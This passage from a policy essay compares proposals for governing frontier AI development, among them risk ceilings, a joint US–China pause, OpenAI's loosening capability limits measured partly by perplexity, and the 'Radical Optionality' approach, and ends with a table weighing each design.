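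The ceiling also depends on knowledge that experts are least likely to agree on. Suppose three assessors with equal weight estimate the monthly risk of the giant model at 0.1%, 0.3% and 2.9%. The average is 1.1%, so the company cannot go ahead. If the government replaces the third assessor with one who says 0.5%, the average falls to 0.3% and the company can. Hayek objected to giving officials this kind of discretion. AI Futures Project admits that officials could use such a system to punish a company they dislike, whereas a limit on compute applies equally to all the leading companies.

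None of these American rules would stop another country from allowing the run. The group argues that the rules would still slow Chinese companies, because those companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. The group would loosen the risk ceiling if China sped up, and it wants an international agreement as early as possible.

Plan A itself offers far more protection, because the two countries with most of the large AI projects would slow down together. Rodriguez and Cox say that development under the plan pauses in the mid-2030s, at AI that outperforms top experts. If researchers cannot make more capable AI safe, the pause may continue indefinitely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, does not expect them to solve the problem in time. A long or even permanent pause is therefore a serious possibility, and an expiry clause would only force governments to choose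 between renewing the pause and accepting the danger of more capable AI.

### Limits that loosen

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would tie its limits to progress in safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes it as an agreement among AI labs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows and as people become more capable. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can reliably track what its model is doing.

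OpenAI wants to measure ability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words or word parts in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that came next. A model that gives each correct word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4. If it gives each a 50% chance, its perplexity is 2, so a lower score is better.

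Perplexity has an advantage over most tests of ability because engineers can often forecast it from smaller training runs, so the company might know in advance whether its giant model would cross a threshold. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture the gains from reasoning at length before answering. A model could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still become much more capable.

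Perplexity is also an odd measure of how far AI has surpassed people. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found in 2022 that people predict the next word of a text worse than even small language models. Someone would therefore have to choose other tests for a limit "relative to people".

Allowing the limit to be loosened is a good idea. Unlike most members of the whaling commission, companies that want to build larger models would have a reason to produce the evidence for loosening it. They would also have a reason to exaggerate that evidence, so outsiders would have to check it.

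Faisal points out that the proposal gives no initial figure for the limits, no timetable, no means of enforcement and no role for governments. It is therefore unclear who would rule on the giant model. If the labs enforced the limits themselves, a company that stayed out could train whatever it liked in any country that allowed it. Altman and Brockman say that shared standards should protect careful companies from faster rivals, but the standards could do this only if they bound every serious rival.

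### Preparing now and deciding later

Winter and Bullock (2026) propose in *Radical Optionality* that governments avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on their ability to regulate later. They think that within ten years AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but that nobody can yet predict its dangers well enough to write detailed rules. A 1992 American law on home taping, for example, was mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed, because personal computers changed how people copied music.

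They recommend measures that cost companies little:

- Companies report their safety tests and security measures to the government, and auditors verify that they follow their own safety policies.
- Employees can report serious dangers without losing their jobs.
- Governments test models, share the results with allies and hire more experts. Britain already gives its AI institute about ten times the funding of the American one.
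- Agencies define which models a law covers, so that they can update the definition quickly.

The last measure addresses a problem that California nearly had. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million.

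Waiting can make sense when a rule would be hard to repeal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a strict rule is worth 100 if AI turns out to be dangerous and −60 if it does not, and the two are equally likely. Adopting the rule now is worth 20 on average. If the government waits a year and learns whether AI is dangerous, it adopts the rule only if it is. Waiting is then worth 50 on average, minus half the harm that dangerous AI would do during that year, so waiting is better if that harm would be less than 60. An irreversible catastrophe would be far worse than that, and the calculation assumes that officials learn enough in a year to decide.

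Winter and Bullock's measures make officials more likely to learn of a danger in time, but knowing about it is not enough to stop it. Officials may still have to wait for a new law, and Congress passed only 27 in 2023. An automatic trigger, or "if-then" rule, could avoid that wait. Critics fear that a more capable agency will look for reasons to act. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agency, and they leave out wider emergency powers because a government could abuse them.

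The company could train its giant model under this plan. It would report what it found, and officials might test the model, but they could stop the training only if a law or an if-then rule already allowed it. Other countries could make their own decisions. Winter and Bullock oppose a treaty against building the most advanced AI, partly because authoritarian states would probably continue the research. Their plan therefore offers little protection against the least careful country, but most of the other designs would need the experts and reporting systems it creates. Hadfield and Clark note that even their private regulators need a capable government office to license and supervise them.

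### Combining the designs

Governments could combine several of these designs in layers, like those Ostrom found in large systems for managing shared resources. They could build expertise now and join a certification scheme later. Within the scheme, each country could let private regulators compete over AI in banking and hiring, where mistakes are frequent and mostly local. Only the largest training runs would need a second country's approval. Both countries would review the same evidence, and a company could not escape a refusal by moving to another member country. It could still look for a country outside the scheme with enough chips, so export controls matter more to this arrangement than import bans.

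The table compares the designs as their authors describe them, without such combinations.

| Design | Knowledge required | Variety kept | Exit kept | Protection against the least careful member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Moderate: whether each national regulator meets the minimum | High above the minimum | Companies can move between members; a country that leaves loses trade | Moderate, but weak against a large power or a military project |
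| Regulatory markets | Moderate: which outcomes to require and how to measure them | High | High; companies can also change regulators | Weak for rare catastrophes |
| Tradable permits | Low for dividing up the total, high for setting it | High for uses of AI, none for the total | Low | Moderate for total computing power, weak for the largest runs |
| AI Futures Project's American rules | Low for a pause, very high for a risk ceiling | High between countries | High; companies can train abroad | Weak outside the United States |
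| Plan A | High: when to pause and when to resume | Low for AI development and AI-run industry | Low | Strong if the United States and China both enforce it |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | High: how capable a model is and whether people can monitor it | Depends on details OpenAI has not given | High; no lab has to join | Weak without an enforcer |
| "Radical Optionality" | Low now, high later | High | High | Weak until governments act |
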